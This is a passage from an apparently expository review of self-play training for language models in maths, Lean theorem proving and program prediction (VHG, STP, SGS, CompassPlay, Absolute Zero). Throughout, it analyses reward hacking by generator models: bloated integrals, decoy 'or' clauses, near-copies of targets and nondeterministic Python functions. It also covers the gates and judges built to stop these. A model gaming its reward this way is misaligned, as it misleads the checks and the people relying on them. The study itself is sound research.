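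In the test with human-checked answers, 65% of the labels were correct after five rounds with the band alone. DiagEvo also keeps a memory of the solver's recurring mistakes and uses it to choose what the generator writes about. Adding this memory raised the figure to 72%, and adding the vote-ratio rule raised it to 75%. In a separate comparison, the ratio rule raised maths accuracy by 1.4 points. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that when most attempts make the same mistake, the wrong answer can still win the vote clearly and pass.

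Without the memory, the average question grew from 46 words to 169. With it, questions got harder over the rounds but settled at about 73 words. The reward and its repetition penalty were the same in both cases, so the extra length was not necessary for difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues instead show the generator real problems of suitable difficulty and ask for new ones like them. They had the final solver label questions from each round's generator and compared its labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Agreement rose from 64.5% to 76.5% over three rounds, even as the questions became harder for the base model, so harder questions don't necessarily get worse labels. However, this system has more outside help than R-Zero, since it trains on some human-labelled problems and uses GPT-5.2 to check the labels on the generated ones.

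Other gates check the question itself. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) requires the generator to reach its own answer again in a fresh context, and rejects questions whose answer changes when the wording changes. That could catch the round-table question, since one version might mention numbered chairs and another might not. *RISE* (2026), which covers questions about images, adds a supervisor separate from the generator to judge whether each question is well formed and answerable from the picture, and whether the majority answer is acceptable. These checks can find inconsistencies, but they will pass a flawed question if all the models involved misread it in the same way.

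### Paying only for checked problems

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, separate the question of validity from the solver's behaviour. In VHG, the generator receives an existing problem as a seed and writes a new problem with a reference solution. A verifier then accepts or rejects the pair, and the generator earns

R = 1[valid] × (1 − p),

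where 1[valid] is 1 for an accepted pair and 0 for a rejected one. The pass rate p now measures agreement with the generator's checked solution, and a rejected problem earns nothing however often the solver fails it.

Because VHG checks validity separately, it can return to the plain 1 − p reward and give the full reward to a valid problem that no attempt solves. R-Zero can't reward such a problem properly, because the label must be wrong when none of the votes is correct. But VHG relies entirely on its verifier, since a problem accepted with a wrong reference solution will probably earn the maximum reward.

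### Integrals, with an exact check

Lai and colleagues first tried VHG on indefinite integrals, whose answers can be checked exactly. Solving one means finding a function F whose derivative is a given function f. This can take ingenuity, but checking an answer only requires differentiating F, which is mechanical. The generator supplies both functions, and SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, checks that they are well formed, differentiates F and compares the result with f.

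The generator can therefore start from the answer. Given the seed −1/x, it produced the problem

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx.

One solution is −sin(ln|x|)/x, which is the seed multiplied by sin(ln|x|). Differentiating it with the product rule gives the function in the problem, but someone who sees only the problem has to work out where that function came from.

Both the generator and the solver began as Qwen3-4B-Base, and the generator first studied a small set of demonstrations written by a DeepSeek model. During the first round of training, its output changed as follows:

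| Training step | Valid pairs | Solver's pass rate on valid problems | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 36.2% | 0.20 |
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 0.38 |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 0.62 |

The last column is the valid share multiplied by one minus the pass rate. It suggests why validity improved first. At the start, more than two-thirds of the generator's output earned no reward. Replacing an invalid pair with a typical valid one raised the reward by about 0.64, while lowering a valid problem's pass rate by ten points raised it by only 0.1. After step 50, when most pairs were valid, there was more to gain from difficulty. The share of all output that was both valid and hard (the solver got it right at most 30% of the time) rose from 27.5% at step 50 to 58.5% at step 200.

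A quarter of the pairs were still invalid at the end. The verifier kept those away from the solver.

### General maths, with a language model as judge

Most maths answers can't be checked as easily as an integral, which can be differentiated. For general maths, Lai and colleagues filter problems with simple rules and then a language model. The rules reject malformed output, missing or multiple final answers, near-copies of the seed, and degenerate answers. DeepSeek V3.2 then judges whether the problem is well posed, whether the solution is correct and complete, and whether the new problem is related to the seed without copying it. Problems are used to train the solver only if their pass rate is between 10% and 90% and a second judge, GPT-5.4, also approves them.

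To prevent bloat, the prompt instructs the generator to choose a problem whose solution fits in eight concise sentences and under 300 words, to add one clean extra step of reasoning, and to avoid introducing new theorems or much larger constructions. The judge's checklist doesn't mention length, so these instructions aren't conditions for the generator's reward.

The generator turned "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" into a neat question about how many divisors of 10! are perfect squares, which requires a new idea about even exponents. Other results show that difficulty has little to do with merit. One seed gives the values of tan((B − C)/2)·tan(A/2) and tan((C − A)/2)·tan(B/2) for a triangle with angles A, B and C, and asks for tan((A − B)/2)·tan(C/2). The generator added the condition that the sides a and b satisfy a/13 = b/15. By the law of tangents, the requested quantity equals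 (a − b)/(a + b), so the added condition immediately gives the answer of (13 − 15)/(13 + 15) = −1/14. The original conditions already imply that ratio, so the generator only added a large hint to the original problem.

Lai and colleagues list this problem among their challenge problems, and the base model failed it on every sampled attempt. It is well posed and has a definite answer, so it should pass a validity check. Lai and colleagues had told the judge not to require new problems to be harder than their seeds.

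### How much of the gain comes from the verifier

VHG beat R-Zero by a wide margin on integrals. The next table shows the chance that a single attempt is correct (pass@1) on two sets of problems from MIT's Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, and on a "stress test" of problems from textbooks and online sources.

| Training | Competition | Qualifier | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
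| R-Zero, three iterations | 30.5% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| The same, with demonstration data | 42.9% | 66.6% | 57.4% |
| VHG, one iteration | 45.4% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| VHG, three iterations | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% |

The 20.5-point gap between VHG and R-Zero on competition problems does not isolate the verifier's contribution. Unlike R-Zero, VHG also starts from real problems, learns from a stronger model's demonstrations and mixes other data into the solver's training. The two systems also use different difficulty rewards. Lai and colleagues say they are comparing complete systems, and they did not equalise computation.

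Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a generator, is a more informative comparison. Its competition score was 38.8%, or 42.9% with the demonstration data added, and VHG's first iteration scored only 2.5 points above the higher figure. Averaged over all the integration problems, VHG's first iteration led ordinary training by 4.3 points and the version with demonstrations by 5.9. Its lead grew over the next two iterations, but those used extra training that the other methods didn't get.

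VHG's advantage was even smaller in general maths. The base model scored 56.8% overall, R-Zero's best iteration 66.2%, ordinary reinforcement learning 67.6% and VHG 69.0%. VHG's gain over ordinary training was about 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could matter for a difference this small. R-Zero did fairly well, since it used no human-written problems or answers and still came within 1.5 points of ordinary training.

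The most direct evidence for the verifier comes from Lai and colleagues, who applied the exact integral check to both systems' questions. R-Zero's valid problems were concentrated among those where most of the solver's answers matched, whereas VHG produced more valid problems at the hardest end. Valid problems that the solver never got right made up 4.6% of VHG's output in the first iteration and 8.7% in the third.

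I would hesitate to claim that the verifier does more than keep hard problems valid. To test how much it helps the solver, we would need a run of VHG with the same seeds, demonstrations and reward but with the verifier switched off. Lai and colleagues don't report one.

### Integrals that keep getting longer

Even a perfect validity check doesn't stop the generator from making problems longer. Lai and colleagues measured the size of each valid integral by counting its operations, variables and constants. The average rose from 24 to 31 to 44 over the three iterations, and the median from 24 to 28 to 41, so a few very large expressions don't explain the increase. The integrals grew mostly by gaining terms. The depth of nesting, meaning functions inside other functions, rose only from 6.2 to 7.2.

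Some of this growth comes from the procedure. After each iteration, VHG adds some of its own verified problems to the pool of seeds, so the generator increasingly elaborates on problems it has already elaborated. The prompt that produced the original demonstrations also called for changes that would obscure where the integral came from. Unlike the general-maths prompt, the integral prompt sets no limits on how complicated a problem should be.

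The published examples suggest that part of the extra size is just untidy algebra. One seed is

S(x) = 3e^∛x · q(x), where q(x) = x^(2/3) − 2∛x + 2.

The generator multiplied it by ln x, differentiated, and left the result as three long terms:

x^(−2/3) · e^∛x · ln x · q(x) + (3/x) · e^∛x · q(x) + 3e^∛x · ln x · (⅔x^(−1/3) − ⅔x^(−2/3)).

But the derivative of S is simply e^∛x, so the first and last terms add up to e^∛x · ln x. The whole integrand simplifies to

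e^∛x · ln x + (3/x) · e^∛x · q(x).

The other challenge integral that Lai and colleagues print is built the same way. It multiplies a seed by ∛(x + 1) and leaves a three-term expression that simplifies to 1/(1 + ∛(x + 1)). The base model failed both problems on every sampled attempt. These two examples show that an integral can be longer than the underlying mathematics requires and still receive the full reward, though they can't show how common this is. Similarly, a theorem generator can pass a proof checker with needlessly complicated statements.

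Larger integrals tend to be harder for the solver. In the first iteration, problems from hard seeds averaged 32 elements and a 7% pass rate, compared with 18 elements and 22% for problems from easy seeds. Lai and colleagues present this as a description, not a controlled experiment, and hard seeds could produce difficult problems for reasons other than size.

The solver kept improving on problems written by people as the integrals grew longer, which suggests that the growth did no serious harm. Its competition score rose from 45.4% to 49.7% to 51.0%, and it also improved on tests outside integration, including programming and graduate-level science questions. But its gains across all the integration tests shrank from 20.0 percentage points in the first iteration to 2.9 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The longer problems may have been poorer practice, or the solver may already have learned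 most of what this kind of training could teach it.

The growth probably combines real difficulty with unnecessary algebra, and there is no sign yet that it hurt the solver. Simplifying every integrand with SymPy before giving it to the solver could separate the two. If pass rates stayed low, the difficulty would lie in the integration, but if they rose sharply, much of the generator's reward would have come from the unnecessary algebra.

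## True but needlessly complicated theorems

The exact check on integrals covers one narrow kind of problem. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, allows a similar check for almost any theorem. A user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the Lean compiler accepts the proof only if every step follows from the premises, the axioms or theorems already proved.

Posing problems as formal statements in Lean rules out several kinds of degenerate item. A formal statement has no ambiguous wording and no answer key that could be wrong. If Lean accepts the solver's proof, the statement is true, even if the solver found the proof by guessing.

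A failed proof attempt doesn't show whether a statement is false or just too hard, although a proof of its negation would show that it is false. A theorem can also be true only because its premises contradict each other. No number is both above 5 and below 3, so any conclusion follows from n > 5 and n < 3, and Lean will accept the proof.

Automatic checks can screen statements before anyone tries to prove them. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 to write 12,289 statements modelled on 40 files from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean could parse 10,950 of them. Only 4,130 were new, meaning that a search command could not prove them directly from the library or from earlier output, and an automatic proof tool also failed to prove 3,776 of those. These checks don't measure whether a theorem is worth proving, and Onda and colleagues point out that some of the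 remaining statements may be false.

### STP and its filter for inelegant statements

*STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) uses one language model as both generator and solver. The generator receives a theorem the solver has already proved, its proof, and usually a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof relies on. It then writes a new, related theorem. The solver attempts this theorem 32 times, and Lean checks each attempt.

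STP trains the generator on its own best output. To qualify, a theorem must have a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, or one to eight correct proofs out of 32. The proof must also use the lemma given to the generator, which keeps the new theorem close to the old one.

Dong and Ma added a filter to discourage artificially hard theorems with complicated goals. It gives each theorem the score

E = length of its shortest correct proof ÷ length of its statement

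and drops the lowest-scoring fifth. A 400-character statement with a 40-character proof scores 0.1, while a 100-character statement with a 400-character proof scores 4. The filter therefore removes theorems that take a long time to state and almost no time to prove.

However, a long proof may be tedious rather than deep. Dong and Ma give a proof by their solver that 24 divides p² − q² for any primes p ≥ q ≥ 5. It lists eight possible remainders for p and eight for q, then has Lean check all 64 combinations. This theorem is respectable, but a clumsy statement that needed the same kind of casework would also score well. The cutoff is relative too, so if every statement in a batch becomes more bloated, the filter still removes only the worst fifth. Onda and colleagues make the more general criticism that such filters may not fully capture elegance or relevance.

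Some of the theorems that got through were merely odd. One from the last round states that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so the theorem is true but weaker than it should be. Dong and Ma thought it might still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

They also had trouble with variety. In early experiments, most of the generated theorems were algebraic manipulations, even when the starting theorem came from number theory. In response, they matched each unproved theorem in their dataset to the most similar generated ones, and gave a generated theorem more weight in training the more matches it had, up to a cap.

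STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements, compared with a previous best of 13.2%. Many of the rest are probably unprovable, since 13 of the 20 that Dong and Ma checked by hand had no proof. The generated theorems helped by giving the solver something to learn from. In a parallel experiment with Isabelle, another proof language, the solver succeeded in only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved dataset statements, but it proved at least 47% of the generated theorems. Dong and Ma's ablations don't isolate the contribution of the elegance filter.

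### Self-Guided Self-Play

A practice theorem should ideally help the solver towards a harder theorem that it can't yet prove. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), an early proposal for self-play in theorem proving, points out that if nobody has proved the harder theorem, nobody can be sure which theorems would be useful practice for it.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen, Dong, Ma and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) introduces Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), a system with a generator, a solver and a judge called the Guide. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open language model trained for Lean.

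The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, which software had translated into Lean from ordinary maths problems. Bailey and colleagues had removed easy targets, targets whose negation a prover could prove, and targets that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. Each round then goes as follows:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the generator writes one related theorem. Its prompt asks for something simpler that would help to prove the target and is not the target with the variables renamed.
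2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every generated theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The Guide compares each generated theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems with a pass rate of 1/2 or less, and the generator trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the Guide's score.

The difficulty part is 1 − p, but it is zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide gives marks for relevance (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundant premises (0 or 1, where 1 means there are some). Its score is

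relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8. If complexity is 3 or 4, the score is automatically 0. SGS multiplies the two parts, then rescales the results within each batch. This table gives the product before rescaling for some invented theorems, assuming that none is among the easiest 30%:

| Theorem | Proofs found | Difficulty part | Guide's score | Product |
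|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma, simple conclusion | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 5.25 |
| Useful lemma, simple conclusion | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated theorem, simple conclusion | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 3.5 |
| Long chain of unrelated "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| False, or beyond the solver | 0 of 8 | 0 | Any | 0 |

As in VHG, the two parts are multiplied, so difficulty can't make up for a score of 0. The formula penalizes irrelevance less heavily, since an unrelated theorem can still get half the maximum score for being tidy. In the table, such a theorem earns as much as a useful lemma that the solver proves half the time.

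### Why a chain of "or" clauses pays

Consider this made-up theorem. For every natural number n, at least one of the following holds:

n < 10, or n² > 90, or n is prime, or n + 1 is prime.

The first two clauses are enough to make the theorem true, and proving this takes only the fact that 10 × 10 is more than 90. If n is below 10, the first clause holds. Otherwise n² is at least 100, so the second holds.

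The usual way to prove an "or" statement in Lean is to choose one clause and prove it. That fails here because none of the four clauses is true for every n. The solver has to find the right way to split the problem into two cases, then prove a different clause in each. The clauses about primes are decoys, and a solver that starts with them may never get back to the easy argument. Lean's automatic tools could probably handle an example this small, but a statement with a dozen long clauses gives the solver many more ways to go wrong.

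Adding "or" clauses can also lower the pass rate without risking a false theorem, because a true statement stays true when "or" and any other claim are added to it. Most other ways of making a theorem harder, such as strengthening its conclusion or removing a premise, risk making it false, and the generator gets no reward for a false theorem.

It also makes the theorem less useful, because anyone who uses the four-clause theorem in another proof has to deal with all four possibilities. Proving it therefore brings the solver little closer to the target.

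### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues ran the same system without the Guide's score, so the generator's reward depended only on difficulty. The share of generated theorems with "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

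One target was about the sides of a triangle. Late in training, the guided generator produced a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural first step towards proving the target by cases. The unguided generator produced a convoluted string of alternatives.

SGS already had a length penalty, but it applied only to outputs that used more than 80% of the model's limit of 8,192 tokens (pieces of text). A theorem can become absurdly long without getting near that threshold.

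The solver proved fewer targets with the unguided generator than with the Guide at every point in training, even though the unguided generator gave it many more provable theorems to train on. The surplus was especially large after about four million model outputs, when the long "or" statements came to dominate the generator's output.

To estimate where each version would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets proved so far:

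R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is the number of model outputs, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the share that the curve approaches with unlimited computation. C_mid and B set the curve's midpoint and steepness. The fitted value of A was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

That is a difference of 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for the full system using random halves of its data, A varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap exceeds that threshold only slightly, and the other fit has its own uncertainty. The refits also came from a single training run, so they don't measure how much A would vary across runs. The Guide's consistent lead during training is better evidence that it helped, though the benefit was modest.

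Bailey and colleagues report that the full system's final solve rate was 7% above that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, and most of that improvement remained without the Guide. The degenerate theorems took up practice that could have been more useful, but they didn't make the solver collapse.

The claim that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable was made about systems that generate programs. Lean is about as strict as a gate can be, and the solver did keep improving with Lean in place, but the generator still filled its output with contrived theorems.

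### Freezing the generator or hiding the targets

A generator can't learn to exploit its reward if it isn't trained. Bailey and colleagues also tried keeping the generator in its initial state. Similarly, when Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof works on a particular problem, it uses a fixed Gemini model to write related ones.

In another variant, the generator was rewarded only for difficulty and wasn't shown any targets. A fixed prompt asked it for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics.

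| Version | Generator sees a target | Generator's reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Difficulty × Guide's score | Best |
| No Guide | Yes | Difficulty | Second |
| Frozen generator | Yes | None (no training) | Third |
| No targets shown | No | Difficulty | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

As the solver improved, it mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen generator tended to write, and the number suitable for training fell. Without new practice, the system gradually turned into ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. Freezing the generator did prevent reward hacking, but over the whole run, a generator that could adapt was more useful, even though most of its theorems were bloated.

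Showing the generator a target mattered more than the Guide did. Without targets, the generator wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver but didn't help it solve the targets. The versions in the second and last rows both lack the Guide and differ mainly in whether the generator sees a target. That difference accounts for the unguided system's entire advantage over the baseline.

Choosing unsolved targets also discourages copying. If the generator repeats its target, the solver will probably fail all eight attempts, and the reward is then zero.

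Bailey and colleagues looked for evidence that the generated theorems helped the solver work up to its targets. For the last 300 targets that SGS proved, they checked how often the accompanying theorem had been suitable for training. The share rose as the solver got closer to proving the target. This would be expected if the practice helped, but it could also happen if the solver was improving in that area for some other reason and became able to prove both the theorem and the target.

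### When the solver stops varying its answers

The difficulty reward depends on theorems that the solver proves on some attempts but not others, a weakness the Guide can't fix. Bailey and colleagues also tried training the solver with CISPO, a newer reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The solver soon gave much the same proof every time, so most pass rates were either 0 or 1, and SGS gives no reward for either.

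The generator got almost no reward, so it couldn't learn, and the system's fitted solve rate was essentially the same as with CISPO alone. The main experiments used a simpler method that trains only on correct proofs of theorems the solver fails to prove at least half the time. This kept the answers varied enough for the generator to keep learning.

### Limits of the Guide

Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's rubric by doing a long test run, looking for flaws in the generated theorems and telling the Guide to mark them down. The final rubric explicitly mentions "or" clauses and gives the worst complexity mark to a conclusion with three or more that are largely unrelated. So the low share of "or" conclusions in the guided run mainly shows that the generator's output fit the rubric. The measure of whether the Guide improved training is the number of targets proved, and that difference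 was small.

A rubric written this way covers only the tricks that have already turned up. For example, it doesn't mention contradictory premises, although Bailey and colleagues say in their prompt for screening the targets that these make a theorem trivially true. Nothing suggests that their generator exploited this, but a longer run or a more capable generator might find gaps that their test run didn't.

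The Guide also stays fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples of properly formatted scores, because the original model got the format right only 54.7% of the time. They expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, since what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves. One remedy they suggest is to train the Guide on the solver's history, with high scores for theorems that were soon followed by a proof of the target.

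Bailey and colleagues tested SGS on only one size of model, with 7 billion parameters. After 6.3 million outputs, it had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did with four attempts per target. However, the smaller model had trained on those targets for many rounds, and the larger one hadn't. Bailey and colleagues expect larger models to benefit too, mainly because they should write better theorems. A larger generator might also be better at writing theorems that satisfy the rubric without being useful.

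On the same targets, SGS overtook STP after about a million outputs. This doesn't show that the Guide is better than STP's elegance filter, because the systems also train their solvers differently, and STP starts from theorems that its solver has already proved.

### Rewarding usefulness directly

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the judge with a measurement of what the solver would learn. It adapts the SGS code and uses the same 3,323 targets, but shows the generator a target that the solver has already proved. Training on a proof would push the solver's weights in some direction. CompassPlay compares the directions for the new theorem's proof and the original target's proof, and rewards the generator more when they are closely aligned.

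The generator learned to copy the original theorem, since that was the surest way to match it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies. In an audit of an earlier round, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing. These theorems were true and as tidy as the originals, but the solver had already proved them.

The fix was to multiply the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much of their wording the two statements share. From the 60th round on, near-copies stayed below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, this version had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 for a generator rewarded only for difficulty. It also reached 2,010 with 40% less computation. Each version was run only once, so the 21-target difference could be chance.

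Novelty alone was a poor objective. A generator rewarded only for differing from the original did slightly worse than one rewarded only for difficulty.

### Theorems that open up new territory

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask what makes a generated theorem useful when there is no particular target. They start from the observation that generators tend to write complicated theorems instead of fundamental ones. They cite STP, which needed an elegance filter, and Minimo (*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024), which learns mathematics from axioms alone and whose theorems became longer without becoming deeper.

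One method treats all theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are neighbours if any solver of the type being trained would have similar pass rates on them. A generator takes a theorem that the solver can prove and moves to one of its neighbours, which the solver should have a reasonable chance of proving. The solver trains on the new proofs, and the process repeats.

Chen and Li prove that even random moves can make the number of provable theorems grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Their proof mainly requires the network to be well connected, so that any finite group of theorems has many links leading out of it. They also assume that the solver trains successfully in each round and that the generator can always find a theorem's neighbours.

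A solver could prove a huge number of theorems that are all minor variations on one idea, such as ever more complicated arithmetic. So Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few steps of something the solver can prove. Suppose two solvers can each prove six theorems. If the first solver's theorems are in one tight cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second has more theorems within reach because it has more proof ideas to build on.

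By this standard, a theorem is useful if it helps the solver prove theorems it couldn't prove before. Adding another "or" clause to a familiar theorem increases the number of theorems proved, but if the proof uses the same idea, the solver probably stays in the same cluster of theorems. A difficulty reward can't detect this, because a theorem that needs a new idea and a tangled version of an old theorem can both have low pass rates.

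Chen and Li's improved generator looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the network. They analyse an idealised network made of clusters of M theorems, where all the theorems in a cluster are neighbours and each cluster has links to r others. When M is much larger than r², their bound on the number of steps this generator needs to spread across the whole network is roughly M/r² times smaller than the bound for random moves. If each cluster has 1,000 theorems and links to five others, that factor would be about 40, ignoring a constant.

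The Guide assesses whether a theorem would help with one chosen target, so it can favour a narrow lemma that has no other use. Chen and Li's measure favours breadth and needs no target, but it requires knowing which theorems are close to one another. They propose training a model to estimate this, and prove that the estimates can be accurate under certain conditions, though real theorems may not cluster as neatly as those conditions require.

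## Programs whose output is unpredictable

A generator can create a problem by writing a short Python function, with the task of predicting its output for a particular input. Running the function gives the answer, so there is no need for R-Zero's majority votes or Lean's formal proofs. But the answer is only meaningful if the function returns the same result every time.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to write programs and to answer questions about them. They used no human-written problems, and the only program they supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

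One of their reconstruction items uses a function that takes a list of numbers, changes 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 0, leaves 4 unchanged, and adds up the results. The solver sees five lists with their totals. Once it guesses that the function gives each number its own value and adds those values up, the totals are just enough to work out all five values. Python then tests the solver's program on five more lists.

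The generator's reward is based on eight attempts at each item. It equals 1 − p, except that an item earns nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds. Python also checks each program before the item can enter the training pool:

1. The program must run without an error and return something.
2. It must not use certain modules, including those for random numbers, dates and times, and running other programs.
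3. It must return the same output when called twice.

A program that fails any of these checks earns the generator −1, so the checks affect its reward as well as the pool.

The method raised the average coding and maths score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code from 40.2% to 50.4%, and that of the general-purpose version from 39.8% to 46.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose model only as a solver, and merely prompted it to write programs, it still reached 45.4%. Rewarding the generator for difficulty therefore accounted for only 1.4 points of that model's improvement.

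### Two lines that only look hard

Consider this made-up function:

```python
def f(word):
    return "".join(set(word))
```

One program with unpredictable output puts the letters of a word into a set, a Python collection with no guaranteed order, and then joins them into a string. For the input "cat", it might return "tca" in one run and "act" in the next.

The order depends partly on each letter's hash, a number that Python computes from the text. These numbers stay constant within one Python process but are unpredictable between runs, according to the Python documentation. LWN, a technology news site, reports that Python's developers introduced the randomness because attackers could use predictable hashes to overload web software.

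The question looks hard because the solver can work out which letters appear but can only guess their order. The letters of "cat" have six orders, each roughly equally likely. If the solver spreads its guesses evenly, each has about a 1 in 6 chance of matching the recorded output. As with a multiple-choice question that has an arbitrary key, lucky guesses give the generator a high reward, about 0.60 on average. If the solver answers "cat" every time, it usually fails all eight attempts, and Absolute Zero gives the generator no reward.

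Absolute Zero's checks would probably miss this function. Its published checking code calls the function twice in the same Python process, where the hashes don't change, so both calls return the same string. The list of banned modules doesn't catch it either, because sets are built into the language. Calls in two separate processes would return different strings for "cat" about five times in six, but for a two-letter word only about half the time. Zhao and colleagues limited the check to two calls to save computation, and they don't report how many unpredictable programs got through.

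Developers can also fix the random seed that Python uses for its hashes. The function would then return the same string in every run and pass any repetition test, but the solver would still have to guess unless it could compute the hashes itself.

### Removing the gate on purpose

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a gate matters by switching it off. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and solver, only on the task of predicting a program's output. With the gate on, they admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With it off, they admitted any program that parsed, including those that crashed.

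They also varied whether each role's reward used the true output. A grounded solver earned 1 for matching the output that Python recorded and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency solver made 16 attempts and earned a reward for agreement among them, so an answer that appeared in 12 of them earned 12/16, whether or not it was correct.

The generator's reward was 1 − p, where p was the share of a solver's eight fresh attempts that matched a reference output. The reference was Python's output for a grounded generator and the output the generator supplied for an ungrounded one. An ungrounded generator can therefore get a higher reward by supplying a wrong output, because a solver that predicts the program correctly will then not match it.

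To separate the effects of training from the quirks of Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language they designed. It has 15 operators and two whole-number variables, x and y. A typical expression might be

ITE(GT(x, y), SUB(x, y), ADD(x, y)),

which means "if x is greater than y, subtract y from x, otherwise add them". With x = 5 and y = 3, the answer is 2. The language has no sets, decimals or randomness, so every expression that produces a value always produces the same one. The base model also had no previous experience with its syntax. Here the gate admitted an expression only if it gave a value for every combination of x and y from −2 to 2, which ruled out DIV(x, y) because y could be zero.

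There are eight ways to combine the two generator rewards, the two solver rewards and the gate. Pu and colleagues ran seven, leaving out an ungrounded generator with a grounded solver and the gate on. The last two columns show the solver's final accuracy:

| Gate | Generator | Solver | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
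| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On Python, training runs succeeded with the gate and collapsed without it under every combination of rewards tried. The runs without it also collapsed on two other tests, finding a program's input and writing code, while the runs with it improved on both.

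With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for matching its own most common answer did almost as well as one whose answers were checked by Python. The most common answer to a clean program is probably often correct, so rewarding agreement tends to reinforce correct reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give answers in the expected form, which doesn't require checking whether they are right.

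### Agreement without accuracy

Self-consistency solvers collapsed in both languages, so Python's unpredictable programs can't be the only cause. Like majority-vote labels, a reward for agreement strengthens the most common answer, whether or not it is right. A program that crashes or has no predictable output may have no right answer, but agreement is still rewarded.

Pu and colleagues tracked how far the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy. On Python without the gate, the difference reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 training steps. The solver was giving the same answer on nearly every attempt, and that answer was almost always wrong. Once all 16 attempts earn the same reward, training no longer moves the solver towards the correct answer.

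The agreement reward also became higher on corrupted items than on clean ones, so a developer could not have relied on low rewards to limit the corrupted items' effect on training.

### Correct grading of unpredictable programs

Solvers graded against Python's actual output collapsed for a different reason. Without the gate, the generator filled the pool with programs whose output depended on hash order, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects (changes a program makes beyond returning a value). The grader correctly compared each answer with a recorded output, but another run could have produced a different output, so rewards mostly reflected luck.

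This explanation is incomplete. A reward based purely on luck should leave the solver's accuracy near its starting value of about 0.14, but accuracy fell below 0.01, so training must have reinforced something harmful. The solver may have learned a response suited to programs that crash, since the open pool admitted those too, but Pu and colleagues don't test this.

Expressions in the small language can't have unpredictable outputs, and the grounded solvers didn't collapse. They started at an accuracy of 0.53 and finished at 0.50 and 0.58. The test had 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, and neither final score is clearly different from the starting one. Pu and colleagues call the language an implicit gate because it guarantees unambiguous outputs.

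### When accurate checking speeds up collapse

On Python without the gate, a self-consistency solver collapsed sooner when the generator had access to the true output of its programs, although such access might be expected to keep training reliable. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox" ("proposer" is their term for the generator).

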